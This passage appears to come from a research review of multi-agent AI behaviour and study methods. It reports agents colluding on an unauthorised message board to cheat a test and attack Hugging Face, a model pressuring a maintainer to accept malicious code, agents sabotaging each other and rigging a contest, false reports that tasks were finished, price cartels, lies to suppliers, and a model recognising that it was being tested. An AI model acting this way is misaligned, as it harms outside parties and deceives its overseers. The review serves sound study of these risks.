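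Effects on truthfulness were small. The researchers compared numbers that had made the first agent more truthful with numbers that had made it less truthful. Average accuracy on a test of common misconceptions differed by 1.0 percentage point for the first agent in a chain of three and by 0.4 points for the last. These experiments used small, older models, and the link between a number and a bias varies between models, so an agent on a different model could pass on the number without acquiring the bias. Still, the experiments show that the success of a written warning against overt persuasion is not enough to judge how hard hidden influence would be to stop.

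### When every agent makes the same choice

Agents can also fail together without influencing each other. In an Anthropic experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

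When agents make similar choices, the group's risk can change even if no agent becomes less reliable. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10 per cent chance of making a particular mistake. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one agent makes it, but practically no chance that all 30 do. If they always choose alike, both chances are 10 per cent. Similarity therefore makes a group safer when one mistake is enough to cause disaster, and more dangerous when other agents could have made up for one agent's mistake.

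Another of Anthropic's experiments shows how actions that are harmless individually can cause problems together. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that sent requests as often as 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. One agent doing this might cause little trouble. The agents' similarity may explain only part of the result, because each agent also had an incentive to send more requests when the others did. Running the experiment with a mixture of models would help separate the effects of similarity and incentives. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test agents did, since they will have different histories and not all be Claude models.

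### Three incidents

Three security incidents in 2025 and 2026 involved several agents. In the first, as Anderson summarises it, the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude in an espionage campaign, dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks for separate sub-agents. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025. Of the three incidents, this is the closest to the coin-toss example, because each task could pass a check that the whole operation would fail. But people chose the harmful goal and arranged the division of work.

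Anderson also describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, announced in August 2026. During cybersecurity testing, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Instances of the model also coordinated with agents in other test runs.

The largest incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI ran a difficult cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. According to Redwood Research, which investigated with the evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), writing about the same investigation, says the attack grew out of the agents' efforts to help each other cheat on the test. OpenAI's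 *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release.

Anderson, who wrote before the full findings were available, argues that the group made its members' failures worse. Some agents reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers were taking part. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) cites another sign of influence, which is that later agents accepted an early agent's mistaken belief about how the test was scored. This is good evidence that beliefs spread between agents, but a belief about scoring is different from a willingness to attack another company.

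A rival explanation is that each agent was already misaligned and the message board mainly brought them together. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that cheating had worked for one of the models in earlier training, which reinforced the behaviour. Of the test's 989 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models concluded that some tasks were impossible, which appears to have motivated them to cheat. Anderson concedes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined may already have been the least well behaved.

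The test conditions also make it hard to call these agents individually safe. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring and used models that refused fewer cybersecurity requests. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's ordinary scaffold and system prompt.

Both readings may be partly right. Agents used attack methods that others had shared, so even a group of already misaligned agents could do more damage than its members could separately. Researchers could test the readings by running the same agents on the same tasks with and without a message board. If isolated agents attacked outside systems just as often, better tests of single agents might have given enough warning. If they rarely did, only a test of the group would have revealed the problem.

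Anderson makes the more speculative prediction that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members, because agents with ambitious goals need more help and so have more reason to recruit others. In the OpenAI incident, though, the swarm pursued only the modest goal of getting the answers to its test.

### Is a swarm an agent?

Anderson suggests that the swarm in the OpenAI incident could also be described as an agent in its own right, one that was less aligned than its members. To test this, researchers would need a formal definition of a collective agent that specifies which agents belong to it, what counts as its actions, how to identify its goals, and when those goals explain its behaviour better than the members' own goals do.

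A group's goals do not always follow from its members' goals. Suppose three agents vote on whether to stop a task, ask a human or continue. The first prefers stopping, then asking, then continuing. The second prefers asking, then continuing, then stopping. The third prefers continuing, then stopping, then asking. A majority then prefers stopping to asking, asking to continuing, and continuing to stopping, so the group has no consistent ranking even though each agent does.

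Researchers could look at the group's behaviour instead. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as an agent when attributing beliefs and goals to it predicts what it will do. This is hard to apply to a swarm because the members' individual goals may predict the same behaviour. Other definitions count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when the effects of its actions changed. Researchers would have to recreate the whole swarm under altered conditions to apply these definitions, and check whether the group adapted as a unit or each member adapted separately.

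The OpenAI incident raises all these difficulties. The collective could consist of the 1,200 agents that used the board or the 700 that joined the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one agent handed its accumulated work to a successor, which assigned jobs across the swarm. This hierarchy makes the swarm look more like a single agent, but each member already had the swarm's apparent goal of beating the test. Agrawal and colleagues' definition of group corrigibility can apply whether or not the group is an agent, because it refers only to each agent's own choices in equilibrium.

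## What happens when agents share a realistic workspace?

The agents in the OpenAI incident set up a message board that nobody had planned. They could not have done this in most of the experiments described so far, because the researchers decide in advance what the agents can do and who can talk to whom. To find out what agents do with more freedom, researchers give them working computers, files, email accounts and lasting memory, and leave them running for hours or weeks. The agents can then build tools, divide up work or get in each other's way without the researchers having planned it.

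This freedom reduces the researchers' control. They can calculate how far players in a prisoner's dilemma fell short of the best of its four possible outcomes, but they can't do the same for a team writing software, which has no fixed list of possible actions and no known best result. Small early differences can also send two runs of the same set-up in different directions, and changing one part of the set-up often alters several others. The conclusions a study can support depend on how much control the researchers keep.

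| Design | What the researchers control | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | The set-up, with one factor varied and the rest fixed | Changing this factor changes the result in this set-up |
| Case study | The set-up, but not what people and agents do in it | This can happen |
| Field observation | Only what they record | This happened, and this often, in this place |

One documented failure is enough to show that agents can fail in a certain way, but observing failures on a website may not reveal their cause, even when there are thousands of them.

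### Searching for software flaws

In August 2026, Anthropic published three experiments of this kind alongside its pricing game. In the first, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They all had the same instructions and shared a forum, and each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code without communicating.

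The table shows results for Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models. Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, are a rough measure of effort.

| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The coordinating agents found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents but used four times as many tokens, so they found about three times as many flaws per token. Much of that advantage arose because Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core directories of each project, while the coordinating agents could search anywhere. Roughly half of the coordinating agents' 266 flaws were outside the core. Counting only flaws in the core, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw.

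The methods may still differ in efficiency. Counting only half of the coordinating agents' 266 flaws gives about 5 per million tokens, compared with 3.2 for the independent agents, and the coordinating agents' 27 million tokens include some they spent outside the core. But these figures come from one long run of each method, so the difference could be luck. A fairer test would let independent agents search everywhere with the same number of tokens. If they also found about 266 flaws, the freedom to choose where to search would explain the advantage, and the forum would have added little.

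Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the coordinating agents missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Anthropic concludes that the methods complement each other, but two runs of the same method might also overlap very little when software contains many undiscovered flaws. Running the independent agents a second time would show how much their own results overlap.

The experiment is more informative about how the agents organised themselves. They built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw without being told to. Anthropic expects such specialisation to outperform uncoordinated searching in future. Anderson accepts that the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token, but argues that coordination would help more in a real attack, because many agents working at once can do more before the defenders respond and can tell each other which kinds of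 weakness to look for.

### Building a game together

Software developers depend on each other more than agents searching for flaws do, because one developer's change can break another's. To study this, Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each team had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository.

The games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds unsuited to human players, so Anthropic compared how the teams worked instead. One measure was the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that the team merged into the main version. The other was code sharing, the extent to which agents worked on the same files.

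To calculate code sharing, let *s* be the share of a file that a given agent wrote. The rest, 1 − *s*, is the work of others. The agent's score is the average of 1 − *s* over all its files, with each file weighted by *s*:

code sharing = sum of *s*(1 − *s*) / sum of *s*

An agent that wrote all of one file and a quarter of another would score (1 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 1.25, or 0.15. This is low because the file it wrote alone counts four times as much as the shared one. An agent that wrote half of every file it touched would score 0.5, and one that worked entirely alone would score 0. Anthropic reports the score of the median agent in each team.

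The two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but often made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. Their merge rate fell steeply as the teams grew, and with 80 agents they merged few of the 876 and 980 pull requests they opened. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, though its sharing was still low in absolute terms.

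A high merge rate is therefore weak evidence of collaboration, since agents can avoid clashes by hardly working together. Low code sharing is not necessarily a fault, because human programmers often divide a project into parts with separate owners so that they don't have to edit each other's files. To tell good planning from isolation, researchers would have to check whether the separately written parts worked together. All the games were poor, so it is hard to know whether either measure reflected anything a player would care about.

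Anthropic also varied the instructions. One version told the agents which teams to form, such as programmers, artists and testers, and another made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. Neither made much difference. In GT-HarmBench, by contrast, the wording of a single prompt could change a model's choices almost completely. The opening instructions may have mattered less to Anthropic's agents because they read so much of each other's work over 12 hours.

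### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic based its third experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The agents had administrator rights on the server that ran the program, and none of them initially knew about the others. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

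All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work, protect their own and sometimes disguise what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four types:

- *force*, where one agent locked the others out;
- *passivity*, where all but one agent refused to take further part;
- *truce*, where all the agents agreed on a resolution;
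- *not settled*.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly ended within two hours.

With 120 runs, each percentage has a margin of error of at most about nine points, so the difference between Mythos 5 and the two oldest models is far too large to be due to chance. Every model had the same set-up, so the comparison is also good evidence that the choice of model affects how such a conflict ends.

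The 98 per cent figure overstates how peaceful the Mythos 5 runs were, because Anthropic classified runs by how they ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done, and the agents agreed to a truce. Counting every run in which any agent locked out another would better measure the harm done during the runs. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models could take forceful action faster than weaker models, so greater ability did not simply make the agents gentler.

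A truce may also fail the people who gave the instructions. In many truces, the agents removed their sabotage, apologised and asked a human to decide. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which version of the program ran best. The agent writing in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losers then accepted the result and gave up their original tasks. If three people had really wanted three different things, two would not have got what they wanted, because of an agreement they never saw.

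The experiment does not show why the older models escalated. Anthropic suggests that they failed to consider the other agents' goals. Researchers could test this by telling the agents at the start that their colleagues had received conflicting orders. Misunderstanding would be a likely cause if the sabotage then stopped, whereas continued sabotage would mean the agents were putting their own task first despite knowing about the conflict. Researchers could also remove the administrator rights, which most organisations would hesitate to give to three unsupervised agents on one server.

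### Agents of Chaos

Anthropic's agents interacted only with each other, but in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty AI researchers try to trick or break six agents over two weeks. The team set up the agents in February 2026 with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging. Four agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, ran around the clock, used email and the chat service Discord, and could rewrite its own instructions.

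The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices to one another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of its computer showed that it had not. System records were more reliable than the agents' reports, as in the study of secret collusion tools.

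In the first case, several small weaknesses combined. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep a fictional password secret. Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, and the researcher then asked Ash to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After more pressure, it proposed a drastic reset, asked for confirmation, and disabled its own email program. Ash's owner could no longer use the agent's email, and Ash had not properly checked that the secret was gone.

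Shapira and colleagues looked for ways to make agents fail, as security testers do, and did not try to estimate how often failures occur. Twenty experts looking for weaknesses will probably cause more failures than twenty ordinary users, so the ten breaches in two weeks don't show how often agents would fail in ordinary use. The study also doesn't allow a fair comparison between Kimi and Claude, because the agents on each model had different owners and took part in different conversations.

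The set-up also limits which systems the findings apply to. OpenClaw's security guidance advises against letting untrusted people message an agent directly, and the researchers deliberately ignored it. A company that followed this advice would be less exposed to strangers' requests, but many users do not follow security advice, and the study shows what can go wrong for them.

The agents were less independent than their tools suggest. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default and lets it schedule its own jobs, but the agents rarely used these features to pursue a goal. Humans started most of their actions. Even the instruction "check your email and respond when appropriate" took days of correction, because the agents kept answering messages they had already answered. A scheduling fault, which a software update fixed during the study, explains some of this passivity. Still, agents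 often asked for detailed instructions even after being told to act alone. Giving agents tools and time does not guarantee that they will act independently, so researchers need to record who or what started each action.

### Competing vending machines

In a simulated market, researchers can let agents run for a long time without intervening and still score them clearly. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) gave single agents a simulated vending machine to run. Even models that usually made a profit failed in some runs, for example because they forgot orders or misread a delivery schedule. The failures did not cluster around the time the model's working memory filled up, so a lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

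Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harsher version of this simulation. Each agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email and sets its own prices. Suppliers may try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A full run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each gets its own score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares the three models alone and in competition.

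| Model | Average final balance alone (six runs) | Average final balance in the Arena (four games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Every model earned less in competition than alone. GPT-6 Sol's earnings fell by 27 per cent, and it still won three of the four games. Opus 5.5's fell by only 12 per cent, which put it ahead of Grok, but a difference of $164 over four games is too small to rank them. Solo and competitive scores are also easy to confuse. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* presents Opus 5's $11,182 as a result from a competitive market, while Andon Labs lists it as a solo score.

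The agents' conduct is more informative than these small differences in profit. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel (an agreement among sellers to keep prices high) in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 never took part in one, and it considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Those rejections are much stronger evidence that it avoids collusion than its absence from cartels, which could have reflected a lack of opportunity.

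Andon Labs found that all three models, including Opus 5.5, lied to suppliers. A test that looked only for cartels would have missed these lies. The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old supplier's prices.

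The instructions encourage this by telling agents that the company will judge them solely on their bank balance. In Cooperate to Compete, a prompt to deceive when necessary greatly increased deception, so instructions that put less weight on the balance might reduce the lying in Vending-Bench. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced the cartels and lies of earlier Claude models to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and this behavior disappeared in Opus 4.8, which was trained without it. The cartels returned in Opus 5 and disappeared again in Opus 5.5, so a finding about one version of a model may not hold for the next.

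AI companies have few alternatives to the Arena for testing this kind of behaviour. Anderson found in August 2026 that the only multi-agent tests in the companies' system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model, were the Arena and some basic capability tests for Opus 5.

A long and detailed simulation can still look like a test to the agent. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Andon Labs' account of how Claude Fable 5.2 did in the solo version. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap, placed only small orders and finished twelfth. Its suspicion was partly correct, since the benchmark does include dishonest and failing suppliers. If a model refuses to join a cartel while it suspects it is being tested, the refusal is weaker evidence of what it would do in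 a real market.

In late November 2026, Andon Labs replaced the simulation with real customers and money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each launched five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so the ranking mostly reflected how little each model spent. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists businesses selling products as different as funeral programmes and calls from Santa. These businesses have little reason to compete or trade with one another, so this test, though more realistic, is less useful than the Arena for studying how agents interact.

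### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers observations on a larger scale than any laboratory study. It opened in late January 2026 and works like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion based on crustaceans, debated their own consciousness and written manifestos against humanity. Newspapers around the world covered these posts as signs of what AI agents do when left to themselves.

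The number of agents is uncertain. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion*, discussed below, cites a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that about 185,000 agents, 12 per cent of those registered, had posted or commented. It also found that activity surged in the first few weeks and then slowly declined, so data from the launch may not represent how the site normally works.

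It is even harder to tell who wrote the posts. A security hole let people post under any agent's name. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who got around the site's checks to send large volumes of spam. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which collected 61 days of data on 175,036 agents, could not determine whether a given account was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that only agents take part in the conversations. If that assumption is wrong, some of what it measures is human behaviour.

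Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous posting from human-influenced posting by looking at when agents post. OpenClaw agents on Moltbook wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and decide whether to post, but a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the time between an agent's posts by the average time between them. Li treats a result below 0.5, which means regular posting, as autonomous, and a result above 1, which means irregular posting, as a sign of human influence.

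Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were regular, 54.8 per cent were irregular and the rest were in between. Li also traced six widely noticed phenomena, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with irregular accounts or faded sharply after a site shutdown, one came from the site's own suggestions, and one showed mixed signs.

But an agent can post irregularly without human help. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability *q* each time. Li's measure then averages √(1 − *q*) over a long period. For an agent that posts half the time, this is 0.71, which counts as ambiguous. Only agents that post on more than three-quarters of their wake-ups fall below 0.5, so the 15.3 per cent may leave out many autonomous agents.

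Random skipping of this kind cannot push the measure above 1 in the long run, which supports Li's reading of the irregular accounts, but a technical fault can. If an agent posts every four hours but one of its 20 gaps lasts 44 hours, the measure rises from 0 to about 1.5. Moltbook itself shut down for about 44 hours during the study, so the results depend on how the calculation treats that gap.

Li used the same shutdown as a check. Afterwards, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, a far higher share than among accounts overall. This fits Li's explanation, but the first agents to return would be those with attentive owners, and an attentive owner does not necessarily write the posts. In a second check, Li expected promotional language and similar features to be linked to irregular timing, but found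 no significant association.

People also influence agents in different ways. *When Agents Talk* points out that people write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules. The agent's behaviour is still relevant to multi-agent research, since a shopping assistant also follows its owner's instructions. The problem is more serious when a person dictates a particular post, because agents that reply to it are then responding to a human. Timing can help detect sudden prompting, but it cannot distinguish an agent that develops a religious idea from one whose owner wrote the religion into its files.

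Some findings depend less on knowing who wrote each post. In Li's data, 93.8 per cent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and four accounts produced 32 per cent of all comments before the site intervened. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) likewise found little sustained conversation. It leaves open whether the agents were only superficially imitating social media or were social in a way that differs from people. In either case, a large number of posts is not good evidence that the agents formed a society.

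Even these patterns may not be unique to AI, since most comments on human websites may also go unanswered. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which studied claims about identity on Moltbook, calls the lack of a human comparison its most important gap. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* compares Moltbook with Reddit. Because the two sites have similar designs, the comparison helps separate the effect of the participants from that of the site, but it cannot show how many of Moltbook's participants were really agents.

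Researchers could reduce that doubt by running their own agents on the site and logging what triggered each of their posts. They could randomly assign the agents different instructions or models and compare how they respond to the same discussions. They would still be unsure who wrote the posts from other accounts.

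## How many independent observations does one experiment give?

More than a hundred thousand agents have posted on Moltbook, but in one respect the site is a single observation. Its agents read and answer one another, and nobody can restart the site to see whether the religion that emerged there would emerge again. Researchers can rerun a laboratory experiment, but most statistical tests assume that observations are independent, and agents that have talked to each other within a run may not be.

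Suppose researchers run a social dilemma eight times, with eight new agents each time. In four runs, an agent proposes a fair rule early on and all eight follow it. In the other four, nobody proposes one and all eight defect. Half of the 64 agents cooperated. If they had decided independently, that figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. But the agents in each group all made the same choice, so the experiment gives about eight independent observations, and the margin is about 35 points.

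The run is therefore usually the right unit of analysis. Researchers reduce each run to one number, such as the share of agents that cooperated, and compare those numbers between conditions. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the unit of analysis must match the unit that researchers randomised or sampled. If a coin toss decides which groups get a contract, the groups are the units. Agents can count separately when they never affect each other, as in GT-HarmBench's one-round games.

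### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, *r*, measures how alike the agents in a run are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than agents from different runs, and 1 if all the variation is between runs, as in the example above. With *m* agents in each run,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

The effective number of observations is the number of agents divided by the design effect. For 8 runs of 8 agents with a correlation of 0.5 between agents in the same run, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the 64 agents provide about as much information as 14 independent ones.

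| Correlation | 8 runs of 8 agents | 8 runs of 80 agents | 80 runs of 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 640 | 640 |
| 0.1 | 38 | 72 | 376 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 16 | 142 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 80 |

With a correlation of 0.5, making the groups ten times larger adds almost no information, because a run can never give more than 1/*r*, or two, independent observations. Ten times as many runs give ten times as much information, but they cost more.

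According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most correlations among people taught together are between 0 and 0.2. The correlation among agents that share a long conversation could easily fall outside that range. Analysing by run doesn't require knowing the correlation, which is hard to estimate from a handful of runs.

### SocCogEval

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how conversation affects identical agents. Each run of their test, SocCogEval, used eight copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-122B. The copies had to divide a budget among five purposes, either for community grants or for preparing a company's workers for AI. Half received a private brief with one set of priorities, and the other half received a private brief with a different set. The copies then talked in pairs for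 30 rounds, always with a partner from their own half.

Each copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, before and after the conversation. A copy's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in its five trait scores, each on a scale from 1 to 5. In the main control, copies had the same briefs but no conversation. In a second control, each copy worked alone for 30 rounds, writing and reconsidering its views, with as many calls to the model as in the conversations.

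| Condition | Runs per scenario | Drift, community grants | Drift, workforce budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Brief and solo writing | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Brief only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Neither | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

Conversation raised drift above the brief-only level by 0.917 in the first scenario and 0.912 in the second, or about 0.18 points per trait. Differences this large would be rare if conversation had no effect (p = 0.0008 and 0.0039). Some drift occurs without conversation because models generate text partly at random. When the team repeated the questionnaire with this randomness turned off, the brief-only copies did not drift and the differences grew to 1.227 and 1.094, so random answering does not explain the result.

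Solo writing produced about three-quarters of the increase seen in conversation. The remaining gap was 0.230 in one scenario (p = 0.143) and 0.200 in the other (p = 0.392), neither statistically significant. Most of the drift may therefore come from producing and rereading a lot of text, with or without a partner. The effect also varied by model. In later tests with the same number of runs, it was above 1.2 in both scenarios for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but only 0.112 and 0.003 for GPT-4.1 mini.

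The paper's title therefore has limited support. The solo control puts the word "social" in doubt, and greater drift doesn't by itself show that the copies lost independence. If everyone in a medical trial takes a drug that raises body temperature by half a degree, the average changes, but knowing one patient's temperature still doesn't help predict another's. To show dependence, the researchers would have to find that copies in the same run drifted by similar amounts.

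Zheng and colleagues estimated this correlation, and it was no higher when the agents talked (−0.08 and 0.03) than when they had only the brief (0.13 and 0.04). They warn that counting agents separately could overstate the sample by a factor of up to 1.91, but that figure comes from a condition in which the agents never talked. The estimates are too rough to rule out dependence. Each is based on five to eight runs, and in a group of eight, 16 of the 28 possible pairs were of agents in different halves, who could not have influenced each other directly. Analysing by run is still sound advice, because it protects against dependence that the experiment was too small to measure well.

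*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that conversation makes agents alike. Groups of 25 agents, running on small open-weight models, discussed contested topics such as abortion for ten rounds. Each group had a solo control in which the same agents reread only their own replies. The variance in the solo agents' opinions fell by 44 per cent on average, so without this control, conversation would have seemed to cause a change that happens anyway. But in 98 of 108 runs, the group ended with even less variance than its solo control. In 21 runs, all 25 agents finished with exactly the same stance, so asking all of them would give no more information than asking one.

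### Exact permutation tests

Zheng and colleagues calculated their p-values with exact permutation tests. Each scenario had eight conversation runs and five brief-only runs, and each run had one average drift. If conversation made no difference, those 13 averages would be the same whichever runs had the label "conversation". There are 1,287 ways to give that label to eight of the 13 runs. The test calculates the difference between the two groups for each of these ways, and p is the share of differences at least as large as the observed one in either direction.

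In the community-grant scenario, every conversation run drifted more than every brief-only run, and no other labelling of the runs gives as large a difference. The p-value is therefore 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In the workforce scenario, five labellings, including the real one, give a difference at least as large as the one observed, so the p-value is 5/1,287, or 0.0039.

With three runs in each condition, a permutation test can assign the condition labels to the six runs in only 20 ways. Even if all three runs in one condition score higher than all three in the other, swapping the labels gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction. At least 2 of the 20 labellings therefore count towards the two-sided p-value, which cannot fall below 0.10, however large the effect. The minimum is 0.029 with four runs per condition and 0.008 with five.

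Zheng and colleagues ran into this limit when they compared three runs against three to check the role of the agents' memory software. For community grants, a test that treated the 24 agents in each condition as independent gave a p-value of about 0.00000006, while the exact test on the runs gave 0.10. The effect may well be real, but the first figure greatly exaggerates the evidence for it.

Three runs per condition is still accepted. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) used three for each model, while *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used 30 and noted that a single run gives no measure of uncertainty. Three runs can be enough to describe a pattern, or to test it if the test combines several models.

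Separate runs can also depend on each other. Fadel and colleagues reused three random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, across all their models and topics. The seeds set the agents' starting opinions and the network of who read whom, so the 108 group runs contain only three draws of the starting opinions. Fadel and colleagues therefore present their tests as evidence that the result is consistent within this set of runs, not as proof that it generalises.

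### Why the same experiment can give different results

Another team cannot reliably repeat a run exactly by using the same seed, or by setting the model's "temperature" to 0 so that it always picks the most likely next word, though either should work in principle. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a company's servers process many users' requests in batches, and that the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round, a different order can give a slightly different sum. This may change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and every later word then depends on that choice.

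In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much success rates vary between runs for single agents that fix software bugs. At temperature 0, ten evaluations of one agent on the same 500 tasks gave success rates from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent. Runs with a group of agents can diverge at more points, because each agent also reacts to the others.

Exact repetition would help others check a result, but it would not add observations. At temperature 0, the SocCogEval copies that had neither a brief nor a conversation produced identical budgets in all three runs, so those runs give only one independent observation of that outcome.

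A more serious problem is that the model itself may change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten documented releases over 19 months. The usual remedy is to request a dated version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" instead of "gpt-4o", as *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends. All nine providers examined in *Silent Updates* offer versioned names, but none lets an outsider confirm which model is answering.

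Researchers can cheaply monitor models served through an API for changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities they gave to possible next words. They used a permutation test to check whether those probabilities had shifted. Over more than four months, they detected nine likely changes across 14 models hosted by the company Fireworks. The method works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, which 23 per cent of the services on one large marketplace did. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by keeping a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

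A change of model is especially harmful when it coincides with a change of condition. In one of SocCogEval's smaller comparisons, the conversation runs used "deepseek-chat" and the brief-only runs used "deepseek-v4-flash", so any difference between them could come from the conversation or from the model.

### What a description leaves open

Even a team using the same model has to rebuild the scaffold from a written description. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, reviewed 28 published simulations to see whether a reader could do this without guessing. They found that 77 per cent of the details about how software built the prompts and interpreted the answers were missing or incomplete. The papers left an average of 25 choices open, and the original GovSim paper left 20. One person did the scoring, so the exact figures are uncertain.

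Their proposed remedy extends ODD, an established template for describing simulations, with five blocks:

- the agent's architecture, including its memory and possible actions;
- its identity, including the exact text of any character description;
- the model version and settings;
- every call to the model, including the full prompt, the way past events appear in it, and what happens if the answer is unreadable;
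- validation, including the number of runs and the controls.

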